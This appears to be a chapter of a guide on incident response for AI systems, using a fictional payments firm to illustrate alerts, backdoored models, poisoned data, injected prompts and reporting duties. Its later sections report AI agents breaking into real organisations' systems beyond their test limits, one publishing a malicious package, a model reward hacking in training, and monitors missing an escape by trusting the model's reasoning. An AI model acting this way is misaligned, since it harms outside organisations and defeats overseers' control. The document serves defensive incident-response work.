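| 25 | 1.0 | 18% | more than one a week |
| 50 | 1.4 | 9% | about one every 11 days |
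| 200 | 2.8 | 0.3% | about one a year |
| 2,000 | 8.9 | almost none | almost never |

Brackwater processes about 67,000 payments a day and flags roughly 200, so a 20% trigger seems reasonable for daily checks. The same trigger would fire many times a week if applied every hour, because each hour has only about eight flagged payments.

Business patterns can trigger frequent alerts even when the numbers are large. If Saturdays normally bring 25% more flagged payments than Fridays, a rule that compares each day with the one before will fire every Saturday. A sale that brings 30% more payments will bring about 30% more flagged ones, even if the share of fraud stays the same. Brackwater therefore compares the share of payments flagged with the share on the same weekday in earlier weeks. It opens an investigation only if the share has changed by 20% and its anomaly score is also outside the normal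 range.

The alert should trigger on drops as well as spikes in the number of payments flagged. Someone who tampers with a fraud model usually wants it to let payments through, which lowers that number. A rule that triggers only on spikes would miss this and would mostly catch waves of real fraud, when the model is working correctly.

The 20% figure is most useful just after a new model goes into service. When version 15 replaces version 14, Brackwater runs both on the same day's payments. If version 14 flags 200 and version 15 flags 240, the difference can't come from the payments, so it must come from the new model, its data or its settings. If both flag 240, the payments have changed, and the fraud team should look at them first.

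Even this comparison can miss a small backdoor. If version 15 lets through ten payments a day that version 14 would have stopped, the number of payments stopped falls by only 5%. The comparison lists those ten payments, but a normal monthly update also changes some decisions, so someone has to look for what the ten have in common.

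## What happens after an alert fires?

When an alert fires, someone has to find out whether it is real, limit the damage and get the system working properly again. Companies usually write down in advance who does this and in what order, but many of these plans don't yet cover AI. Robert Saul, who runs the AWS team that helps customers with incidents, writes in an abstract published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans.

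The usual starting point is the third revision of NIST's guide SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The 2012 version described a four-phase cycle and was written when most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Revision 3 makes incident response part of a company's everyday risk management and recommends that companies share lessons as soon as they learn them. It leaves out detailed instructions because these change too often and vary too much between technologies.

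The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, supplies some of the missing detail for AI systems in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). That version is still the one in the coalition's 2026 list of publications. NIST was still working from Revision 3 in May 2026, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) described plans to update NIST's incident response practices for attacks on AI.

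### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an intruder with a stolen administrator's login creates a new Brackwater key at 02:51. At 03:10 the intruder starts using it to send 1,000 requests a minute straight to Bedrock, at about a cent each. Log records take a few minutes to arrive, so the alert fires at 03:20.

The time limits below are illustrative and count from the alert, except for the last one, which follows the coalition's recommendation to hold the review within one to two weeks of the end of the incident.

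| Step | Who decides | Time limit | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge | analyst on duty | 5 minutes | 03:23: the analyst takes the case |
| Check context | analyst on duty | 15 minutes | 03:31: nobody planned a load test or approved the key, and the administrator says by phone that they didn't create it |
| Classify | analyst on duty | 20 minutes | 03:33: the analyst records a stolen login, rates it critical and calls the incident lead |
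| Contain | incident lead | 30 minutes | 03:38: the lead has the key disabled and the login suspended |
| Preserve evidence | incident lead | 4 hours | 05:10: the case file holds the logs from every Region |
| Restore | head of the affected service | 1 working day | 11:00: the administrator has a new login, and the team has checked every other key |
| Review | incident lead | 2 weeks | ten days later: the team agrees on what to change |

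By 03:38 the intruder has sent about 28,000 requests, which cost Brackwater $280. If the analyst had slept through the call, the system would have phoned a second analyst after five minutes and the incident lead after ten.

The context check follows the order in Datadog's instructions for a similar alert, *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions*. The analyst first checks whether this user should have made this call from this address. If so, the company can add an exception to the rule. If not, the analyst contacts the user and looks for other activity from the same user or address.

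Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which adds people or changes the time frame, from *elevation*, which brings in higher management. Brackwater calls both escalation, but specifies in advance which decisions need a senior manager's approval. The incident lead can switch off the chatbot without approval, but needs the head of payments to agree before switching off the fraud model, because without that model Brackwater would have to accept card payments without checking them or refuse them all.

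In the coalition's sample division of roles, the incident lead has the final say on taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and legal staff advise. A lawyer is unlikely to be available at 03:38, so Brackwater's lawyers have agreed in advance to a list of systems that the lead may switch off in an emergency.

The coalition also advises copying the evidence before containing an incident. This matters when containment would destroy evidence, as when restarting a server wipes its memory. Here the lead can contain first, because disabling a key destroys no evidence and Brackwater's logs are already in a separate account. Some companies let an intruder continue in an isolated copy of the system so they can watch. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment this way can be dangerous and say that the legal department should discuss it first.

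If several alerts arrive together, the team starts with the one that threatens the most important system or involves damage that would be hardest to undo, rather than the one that arrived first.

The review ten days later finds that Brackwater had no rule to raise an alert when an administrator's account created a key from an unfamiliar address. Such an alert could have reached the analyst before the surge began.

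### Procedure for a surge in requests

1. Slow down or disable the key. Brackwater disables keys instead of deleting them, so that it can undo a mistake.
2. Search the audit log for everything else the same login and address did, especially new keys, new permissions, newly enabled models and changes to logging.
3. Block everything found in step 2 at the same time.
4. Copy the relevant logs from every Region into the case file, including any chat text that would otherwise expire after 30 days.
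5. Replace the stolen credentials and watch the account closely for the next few weeks.

The second step is easy to neglect, because the surge stops after the first. Suppose the intruder also created two spare keys at 02:53 and hasn't used them yet. If the lead disabled only the key causing the surge, the theft could resume within minutes. Temporary keys can also keep working for a while after the login that produced them has changed. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems that nobody is watching.

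### Procedure for an unapproved or harmful upload

If the file hasn't reached a training job, the team moves it to storage that only investigators can open and finds out who uploaded it. Responding is harder if a model has already trained on the file. Suppose Brackwater discovers on 20 January that November's file, which a reviewer had approved by mistake, contains 300 false labels.

1. Quarantine the file and stop any training job that is using it.
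2. List every model trained on it, including experiments and quantised copies.
3. Add every model that somebody built from one of those models.
4. Choose a clean version to run in the meantime.
5. Decide whether to retrain, and from which version.
6. Recheck the decisions that the affected models made.

The model registry quickly identifies version 15. But Brackwater starts each monthly update from the previous version, so version 16 may have inherited the problem even though its own training file was clean. So the registry also has to record which version each model started from.

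The last clean version is 14, which has had no training on fraud since October. The head of payments has to choose between this outdated model and a newer one that may let certain payments through. Brackwater could also run versions 14 and 16 together for a day and block any payment that either one flags, but this would block more honest customers.

Retraining from version 14 takes about seven hours, with one run on a corrected November file and another on December's. Training version 16 further on correct data would be quicker but might not remove a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived later training on clean data. The team also has to check December's labels, because the file may list a fraudulent payment as genuine if version 15 let it through and the cardholder didn't notice.

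Finally, because replacing the model does not affect payments the old model has already let through, a program runs the clean model on the past 50 days of payments, about 3.35 million, and lists those where its decision differs.

Retraining is more expensive when a model takes weeks to train, which is a reason to save checkpoints during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case, though no attacker was involved. In February 2026, a model in training began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic took this as a sign of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to earn training rewards without doing the task. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began.

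### Procedure for an unauthorised edit

In the earlier example, the account "admin-07" raised the chatbot's filter cut-off and added a fake login page to its system prompt at 14:20:10.

1. Freeze the release pipeline, so that no new release overwrites the evidence or builds on the altered settings.
2. Suspend the account that made the edit.
3. Copy the live settings and the memory of one server.
4. Restore the *known good state*, a saved version of the model, data and settings that the company has checked.
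5. Run the tests again before customers return.
6. Find the customers who received bad answers.

The chatbot gives prewritten answers during steps 3 to 5. If the team switches to these at 14:33, the altered prompt will already have produced about 250 answers. The team searches those answers for the fake address and warns the shopkeepers who received it.

Restoring the old prompt without suspending the account might help for only a minute, because the intruder could repeat the edit. Nelson and colleagues say companies should check backups for tampering before using them, then check the restored system and fix the cause of the incident before putting the system back into service.

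It can be hard to tell which saved version is good. If the intruder has had the login since October, they may have approved some of November's changes, so even the newest approved version may be unsafe. Brackwater looks for the earliest sign of the intruder and goes back to a version from before then. It restores the prompt, filter settings and help pages together, because a prompt from one month may not work well with help pages from another. It can return the rented model to an earlier version only if the provider still offers it.

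The coalition recommends restoring service gradually and monitoring it more closely than usual. Brackwater first runs the 200 standard questions, then sends one conversation in twenty to the restored chatbot for an hour before reopening it to everyone.

A freeze can last much longer where no customers are waiting. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production *training environments* (the tasks a model practises on) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, from broken tasks to ones that rewarded cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. Brackwater couldn't hold back updates to its fraud model for a month without missing new kinds of fraud.

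### Which steps can be automatic?

Elastic's AI-run intruder made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds, while Brackwater's analyst took three minutes to acknowledge an alert. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment while also letting staff choose actions by hand. Brackwater chooses between the two based on what would happen if the alert were false and how quickly it could undo the action.

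| Action | Automatic? | If the alert is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow a key down at the gateway | yes | some users wait or have to try again |
| Disable a new key that nobody approved | yes | a developer has to ask for another |
| Stop a training job that uses an unapproved file | yes | the update is a few hours late |
| Restore the approved system prompt | yes, unless someone has declared an emergency edit | the chatbot loses a correction for a while |
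| Disable the chatbot's own role | no | every shopkeeper loses the chatbot |
| Return to an older fraud model | no | the company misses newer kinds of fraud |
| Delete a file, key or log | no | the company may lose something for good |

In the 03:10 theft, automatic disabling would have stopped the key at 03:20 instead of 03:38, saving about $180. In a theft costing $4,000 an hour, the same 18 minutes would have saved $1,200. Disabling the key automatically carried little risk because no shopkeeper's request used it.

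The choice is harder when the traffic may come from a real customer. Suppose a chain of shops connects its help desk to the chatbot through its own key. It normally sends 10 requests a minute and suddenly sends 400. This could be theft or a payout delay affecting all its shops. About 66% of such alerts are real, as with the strict threshold in the earlier example. Brackwater estimates the cost of each response over the half hour it takes to reach someone at the chain:

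| Response | Cost if it is theft | Cost if it is honest | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $120 | $0 | $79 |
| Limit the key to 20 requests a minute | $6 | $100 | $38 |
| Cut the key off | $0 | $500 | $170 |

The figures for harm to an honest customer are guesses, but slowing the key down works well across a wide range of them. A slowed key still allows twice the normal traffic, so the help desk keeps working at a reduced level. With these figures, cutting the key off is better than slowing it down only if the chance of theft is above 98.5%. Brackwater therefore slows the key automatically, phones the chain, and cuts the key off if the chain says that the requests aren't its own. The limit also has to cover tokens, or a thief could send fewer but much larger requests.

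Throttling limits harm that grows with the number of requests. It does little when a single answer can cause serious damage, such as revealing another shop's bank details, so Brackwater ends such sessions at once. Throttling also works only at the gateway, so a key that calls Bedrock directly must be left alone or disabled.

Automatic responses can create problems. Someone who knows the rules could trigger them on purpose, for example by flooding the chatbot from a competitor's account to get that account blocked. People also forget to remove temporary blocks. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure should last, from an emergency fix that must be removed within hours to a permanent change. Brackwater's throttles end after an hour unless a person renews them, and the rule fires again if the surge continues.

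### How AI incidents differ from other software incidents

An ordinary software fault usually has recognisable symptoms, and an engineer can often reproduce it by repeating the same steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on language models tend to cause failures that depend on context and have no clear signature. The same prompt can also produce a different answer each time, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a bad one. The coalition therefore advises keeping the model's original output as well as the prompts and settings.

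A repair is harder to confirm when the fault is intermittent. Suppose a hidden instruction causes a bad answer 5% of the time. If an engineer applies a fix that does nothing and then asks the question 20 times, there is a 36% chance that every answer will look fine (0.95²⁰). The engineer would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The source of the fault may also be in any of several places. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that "poisoning" can refer to training data, a document store, the description of a tool, a chatbot's memory or even the monitoring logs. If Brackwater's chatbot sends someone to a fake login page, the repair depends on where the instruction came from:

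| Source of the instruction | Clue | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | it differs from the approved version | restore the approved prompt |
| Help page | bad answers occur only when the chatbot looks up that page | remove the page and rebuild the search index |
| Saved memory of earlier chats | only one customer is affected | clear that memory |
| Description of a tool the chatbot can use | bad answers occur only when the tool is available | disable the tool and restore its description |
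| The model itself | the bad answers continue without any of the above | go back to an older model |

Finding the source lets the company shut down less. In the third row of the table, for example, the other shopkeepers can keep using the chatbot. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that a company that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to.

Many teams now use AI to read logs during an investigation, but the coalition cautions that attackers can target these tools too. A log of malicious prompts is full of text written to mislead a language model, and one entry might contain an instruction to mark the case as harmless. Brackwater's log-reading model can therefore summarise a case but not close it, and it has no access to live systems.

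### Anthropic's 2026 incidents

An incident can go unnoticed for a long time even when the company has the logs, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target, and their instructions said they had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open.

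The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | the earliest of the other three incidents begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI reports that its own models escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
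| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | it identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | it contacts its partner and the affected organisations |
| August | it finds the January incident |

The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found the other three within a day of starting to look, but it started only because of another company's announcement. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of records afterwards.

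In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, which contained part of the incident weeks or months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

The July review relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and has since agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. The first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

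Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' own behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. A team that had closed the case in July would have fixed the internet connection but not the models' behaviour. Brackwater lets anyone reopen a case because the first diagnosis may be incomplete.

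The changes that Anthropic announced in August include several that resemble the procedures above:

- A classifier checks test runs in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside partners must check before every test that the test system is sealed. Their prompts must tell the model what it may not do, instead of only claiming that it has no internet access.
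- Monitoring after the event now covers most of the company's other internal use of AI agents.

Ending a test automatically is an easy decision, because after a false alarm the test only has to be run again. Anthropic also checked its monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth, and says the new real-time monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI case because they classified the systems as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning. A monitor that also checked network records would have had evidence that didn't depend on that reasoning.

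People can also dismiss an alert that is correct. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes marked flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. At Brackwater, an analyst who closes a high alert as false has to write down the evidence, and a colleague rechecks one in ten of these cases.

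### Exercises and measures

The coalition recommends quarterly discussion exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and practical drills that measure response times. Brackwater rotates between scenarios involving a stolen key, a bad training file and an edited prompt. It also runs one exercise a year at night to check whether anyone answers the phone outside working hours.

Some problems appear only when people carry out the steps. In one drill, Brackwater's engineers tried to restore version 14 of the fraud model and found that it needed a software library they had removed in December. The model file had passed its hash check every month, but nobody had tried to run it. Brackwater now saves the software along with the model and starts one old version every quarter.

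Brackwater measures each incident from the moment the harm began, as far as it can tell:

| Measure | From | To | In the 03:10 theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect | start of the surge | alert | 10 minutes |
| Time to acknowledge | alert | analyst takes the case | 3 minutes |
| Time to contain | start of the surge | key disabled | 28 minutes |

Some companies measure the time to contain from the alert, which would give 18 minutes here but leave out any delay in detection. A single long incident can also distort the mean. If five incidents took 12, 18, 25, 31 and 600 minutes to contain, the mean is 137 minutes, although four of them took 31 minutes or less. Brackwater reports the median, 25 minutes, and the worst case, from which there is usually more to learn.

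These figures leave out undetected incidents. When a company searches its old logs and discovers a break-in from seven months ago, its average time to detect gets much worse, even though its monitoring has improved. A manager judged on that average has a reason not to search old logs. Brackwater therefore separately reports incidents found this way, and counts them in the security team's favour.

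## When are outside providers and authorities brought in?

In the 03:10 theft, Brackwater disabled the stolen key itself. If the intruder had first changed the password and email address of the account's owner, nobody at Brackwater could have logged in, and only AWS could have restored access. How much a company can do alone depends mainly on where its model runs:

| | Rented model (the chatbot) | Own model on rented machines (the fraud model) | Own model on own machines |
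| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds records of requests | Brackwater, if it turned logging on; the provider, if the contract allows | Brackwater | the company |
| Who can link an attacker to other customers' accounts | the provider | the cloud company | police, if anyone |
| Who knows exactly which weights are running | the provider | Brackwater | the company |
| Who can return to an older model | Brackwater, if the provider still offers it | Brackwater | the company |
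| Who can block a stolen key | Brackwater or the provider | Brackwater or the cloud company | the company |
| Who repairs a faulty server | the provider | the cloud company, except for Brackwater's own software | the company |

A company that owns its machines doesn't have to wait for an outside provider, but it also has no provider to call for help. The chatbot uses a model that AWS rents out but another company made. Brackwater's contract is with AWS, which can trace a key but may have to ask the model's maker why the answers have changed.

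### Four reasons to call the provider

| Reason | What Brackwater sends | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected key theft | account number, key ID, Regions, source addresses, first and last suspicious request IDs | a block on anything Brackwater can't disable; a search for related activity; a review of the bill |
| A change in answers that Brackwater can't explain | model version, Region, time of the change, test scores before and after, a few request IDs | whether weights, filters, routing or hardware changed; whether other customers have the same problem |
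| An abuse notice from the provider | the case number and the steps taken so far | the request IDs and times behind the notice; the deadline before suspension |
| Loss of service | error codes, Region, start time, share of requests that fail | whether this is a fault or a suspension; when service should return |

In every case Brackwater also asks the provider to preserve its records, because the provider's copies may expire within weeks. It never sends the secret part of a key, and it redacts any chat text. If it can disable a key itself, it does that before calling the provider.

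Providers are more likely to give a useful answer to a narrow question. When the hourly check detects a change in the model, Brackwater first rules out its own prompt, filters and software as the cause. It then asks the provider, for example, whether anything changed in the London Region between 14:00 and 15:00 on Tuesday, rather than whether the model has got worse. Some providers answer such questions, as Parasail did about its hardware, but others don't reply.

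The provider may also have information it won't share. Under its customer agreement, updated in June, AWS (2026) doesn't disclose a customer's content to third parties unless the law or a binding order requires it. If a thief attacked Brackwater through another AWS customer's account, Brackwater would probably need the police to find out more.

### Contact details that work at night

Brackwater keeps its list of emergency contacts outside its AWS account, with a printed copy, because staff locked out of the account couldn't read it there. The list includes the account number and the people AWS will accept as speaking for the company. Each quarter, the analyst on night duty opens a real but low-priority support case and records how long a person takes to reply.

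Companies also need a way to receive warnings from outside. ETSI's standard requires companies that follow it to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos recommends including time limits for acknowledging and fixing them, and one of his examples sets a limit of 48 hours for a response. That is reasonable for a theoretical weakness but much too slow for a live attack. Brackwater therefore forwards every message sent to its security address straight to the analyst on duty, and it tests this address each quarter too.

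An outside warning may be the only one a company gets. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, the authorities tell a company that someone has been using its chatbot to run misinformation campaigns for six months.

### Contracts and evidence

The European standard requires companies to check an outside provider before working with it, and recommends making sure the provider follows the standard too. Sotiropoulos suggests asking cloud and model providers for evidence that they follow the UK code. If the providers have none, a small organisation can read their documentation and write down what it finds. Operators should also ask model providers and training data suppliers for assurances about safety and data handling.

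Sotiropoulos recommends that cloud contracts cover data protection, access controls, incident response and audits. In one example, a chatbot's developers change providers because the old one refused to put its terms on encryption, data retention and training into the contract.

A small customer like Brackwater, whose chatbot costs about $43,000 a year, is unlikely to persuade AWS to rewrite its standard terms, but it can compare providers' standard terms before choosing one. For example, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets customers request an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security once a year. Such a report describes a company's controls but is weak evidence of how quickly the company will answer an urgent call.

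ETSI also recommends that operators help their own users during and after an incident, and that the two agree in their contract how this will work. Brackwater therefore lists a phone number in its contract with shops and promises to warn them the same day if the chatbot has given out dangerous instructions.

### A backup model

For a chatbot whose rented model fails or becomes unreliable, Sotiropoulos suggests three fallbacks:

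1. Switch to a second provider that the company has already connected.
2. If that isn't possible, use a smaller model on the company's own machines.
3. If neither is available, give prewritten answers.

A second provider can greatly reduce downtime. If each provider were down for 0.5% of the year, about 44 hours, and their faults were unrelated, both would be down at once for only about 13 minutes. In practice the faults may be related, because two model companies can depend on the same cloud. A large failure may also send many customers to the same alternative at once, which may then run out of capacity.

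Brackwater rents its backup model from a company other than AWS because AWS can suspend any or all of a customer's services. A suspension over the chatbot could also stop a backup in the same account and, much more seriously, the fraud model. The agreement also lets AWS end a customer's use of its services immediately if a partner that supplies the technology ends its relationship with AWS. Brackwater keeps the fraud model in a separate AWS account, which makes a shared suspension less likely but doesn't rule it out.

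The backup needs its own approved system prompt, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. It also needs its own logs, baselines and spending cap, or a thief could use its key unnoticed. Every month, Brackwater runs the 200 standard questions on the backup and sends it real conversations for an hour.

Sotiropoulos also advises telling users about a model update at least a month ahead and letting them test it. Brackwater can't give that much notice in an emergency, so it tells shopkeepers in advance which backup it may use and which company would then process their messages.

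### What providers do without being asked

Providers look for abuse on their own systems, and their agreements let them act on what they find. OpenAI may use customers' content to prevent abuse. AWS also looks for customers' keys in public code and can attach a policy that blocks some uses of a leaked key.

AWS may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use is a security risk or could be fraudulent. OpenAI may limit or suspend access in a "Security Emergency", sometimes without warning. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem.

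Neither agreement commits the provider to detecting a stolen key. A provider has little reason to find 2,000 extra requests suspicious if it doesn't know that the key belongs to a small email tool. Abuse notices are therefore a useful addition to Brackwater's own alerts but can't replace them.

Sometimes the abuser is one of Brackwater's customers. OpenAI can ask a company to suspend a particular user's account, and can suspend it itself if the company doesn't act promptly. AWS requires its customers to cut off a user as soon as they learn that the user has caused a violation. Brackwater needs its session tags to find the shopkeeper responsible. Without them, it would have to shut down the chatbot for everyone or risk having the provider do it.

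Criminals also send fake abuse notices, because a threat of suspension makes people click quickly. Brackwater's analysts never follow links in an abuse notice. They log in to the provider's site directly and look for the case there.

### Who pays for stolen use?

The customer usually pays for unauthorised use of its account. Under AWS's agreement, customers are responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. OpenAI's customers are also responsible for all activity in their accounts, and they must promptly report unauthorised access. OpenAI's terms for US government buyers (OpenAI, 2026), which the government's purchasing agency approved in April, include both requirements.

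Providers sometimes waive part of the bill for unauthorised use, but neither agreement requires them to. OpenAI's fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise.

Delay can make a refund harder to get. OpenAI customers have 30 days from the invoice date to dispute an invoice, and they still have to pay the undisputed part. If Brackwater used OpenAI and discovered a December theft on 5 February, it would be too late to dispute an invoice dated 1 January. Brackwater therefore checks every invoice against its own token counts within a week.

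AWS holds customers responsible for fees during a suspension, which may include charges for stored files and running machines. However, it may choose not to bill customers for that period unless it reopens the account.

If AWS is at fault, its agreement excludes liability for lost profits. It also generally limits AWS's total liability to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months, about $43,000 for Brackwater's chatbot. The fees Brackwater owes have no such limit, which is another reason to set a hard spending cap.

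### Outside responders and monitoring services

Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost Brackwater about $700,000 at the assumed $80 an hour. Many companies of its size instead pay a monitoring service, which spreads the cost of night shifts over many customers. For a serious case, a company calls in specialist incident responders, such as Google's Mandiant.

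| Service | What it takes over | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring only | watching alerts, making the first checks, phoning Brackwater | read-only access to alerts, request metadata and the audit log |
| Monitoring with containment | also slowing keys down and disabling unapproved ones | the same, plus a role that can do only those two things |
| Incident response | investigating, collecting evidence, planning the recovery | temporary access to all relevant logs, including some chats; copies of servers, training files and model files |

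An outside analyst sees the surge but doesn't know about the sales campaign. Brackwater therefore shares its launch calendar, its list of approved files and phone numbers for people who can explain unusual events. Without these, the service would either pass on nearly every alert or close some that it shouldn't.

A monitoring company is an attractive target for attackers because one stolen login could expose the logs of all its customers. Brackwater lets its monitoring company search the logs in place instead of sending it copies, records every search, and can withdraw access at any time. Brackwater decides case by case whether the monitoring company may read conversations.

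Brackwater signed its contract with an incident response company in advance, since negotiating prices and data protection terms during a break-in would waste hours. It also checked that the responders could examine a model registry and a poisoned training file, because an expert in office computers may never have done either. Companies with cyber insurance should check which responders the insurer accepts and how soon it expects to be told about an incident.

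### Reporting deadlines

Hiring a responder doesn't transfer the legal duty to report. Several laws may apply, and each has its own trigger:

| Law | Who reports | Time limit | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version | organisations that decide how personal data is used | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | since 2018 |
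| NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive | mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | through national laws, due by October 2024 |
| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | banks, payment firms and other financial companies | 4 hours after rating an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; two later reports | since January 2025 |
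| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | companies that supply the systems | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive | in practice from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | companies that make the models | "without undue delay" | since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days for a critical safety incident, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | since January 2026 |

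The last three rows mostly don't apply to Brackwater, because its chatbot answers questions about payouts, its fraud model is probably exempt from the high-risk rules, and Brackwater doesn't build frontier models. The developer of the model it rents may have to report under both the AI Act and SB 53.

Brackwater has to check the access records before it can rule out a data breach, because the intruder who stole computing power at 03:10 had an administrator's login and could have opened stored conversations. If the intruder saw no personal data, the theft might not require any report.

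The edited system prompt is a more complicated case. Suppose Brackwater has an Irish subsidiary that holds a payment licence and uses the chatbot in its shops too. The alert fires at 14:21 on Tuesday. At 16:00 the team discovers that thieves have used passwords from the fake login page to log in to customers' shop accounts, which contain their names and bank details. At 17:00 the team rates the incident as major under DORA.

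| Deadline | Report | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 21:00 | first report to the Irish financial regulator | the major rating at 17:00 |
| Friday 16:00 | report to the Irish data protection regulator | the discovery about personal data at 16:00 |
| Friday 21:00 | second report to the financial regulator | the first report, if Brackwater sends it at 21:00 on Tuesday |
| One month after the second report | final report to the financial regulator | the second report |

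Brackwater must also warn the people affected without undue delay, because stolen bank details probably put them at high risk. If UK shops lost data too, Brackwater must tell the UK's data protection regulator within 72 hours and check its duties to the UK financial regulator. The Irish subsidiary doesn't have to file a separate report under NIS2, because DORA's reporting rules replace those in NIS2 for financial companies.

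It can be hard to say when a company became "aware" of an incident. European data protection regulators generally count from when the company is reasonably certain that the incident has compromised personal data. The company can investigate briefly first, but it can't extend its deadline by refusing to investigate. Brackwater's case file records when the company learned each fact, and its lawyers have drafted the forms in advance. The first reports can be incomplete because these laws let companies add details later.

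If a breach at AWS affects personal data it handles for Brackwater, AWS has to tell Brackwater without undue delay. Brackwater's 72 hours to report the breach normally start when it learns of it, so a late notice from AWS delays the warning to customers but doesn't make Brackwater's report late.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's breach-reporting deadline to 96 hours, requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, and creating a single place to file reports under several laws. Companies that list reporting deadlines in a response plan need to check them at least once a year.

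### The Medicare breach

A report can also fail because it goes to the wrong inbox. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

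The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password.

| Date in 2026 (Australian eastern time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, around 04:00–05:00 | the agent breaks in |
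| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 14:12 | the agency's security team finds the email |
| 14 September | staff begin to check whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | they confirm it |
| about 19 September | the news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator |
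| 24 September | the public learns of the breach |

The email arrived 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, which may explain the first 54 days. The other 29 days passed after it had documented the case. It may have spent some of them checking the facts, but it could have sent a short first warning much sooner.

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and it went unread for almost 36 hours. The email described a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine tip, although it also explained that an OpenAI model had read files on the server and created a file there. Another week passed before the most senior officials heard. OpenAI caused about 90% of the delay between the break-in and those officials hearing of it, but the government's share would have been easier to avoid. An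 agency could require that any message reporting actual access go to the analyst on duty and to senior staff the same day.

The damage seems to have been limited. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that patient records had been accessed or data deleted. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

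Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

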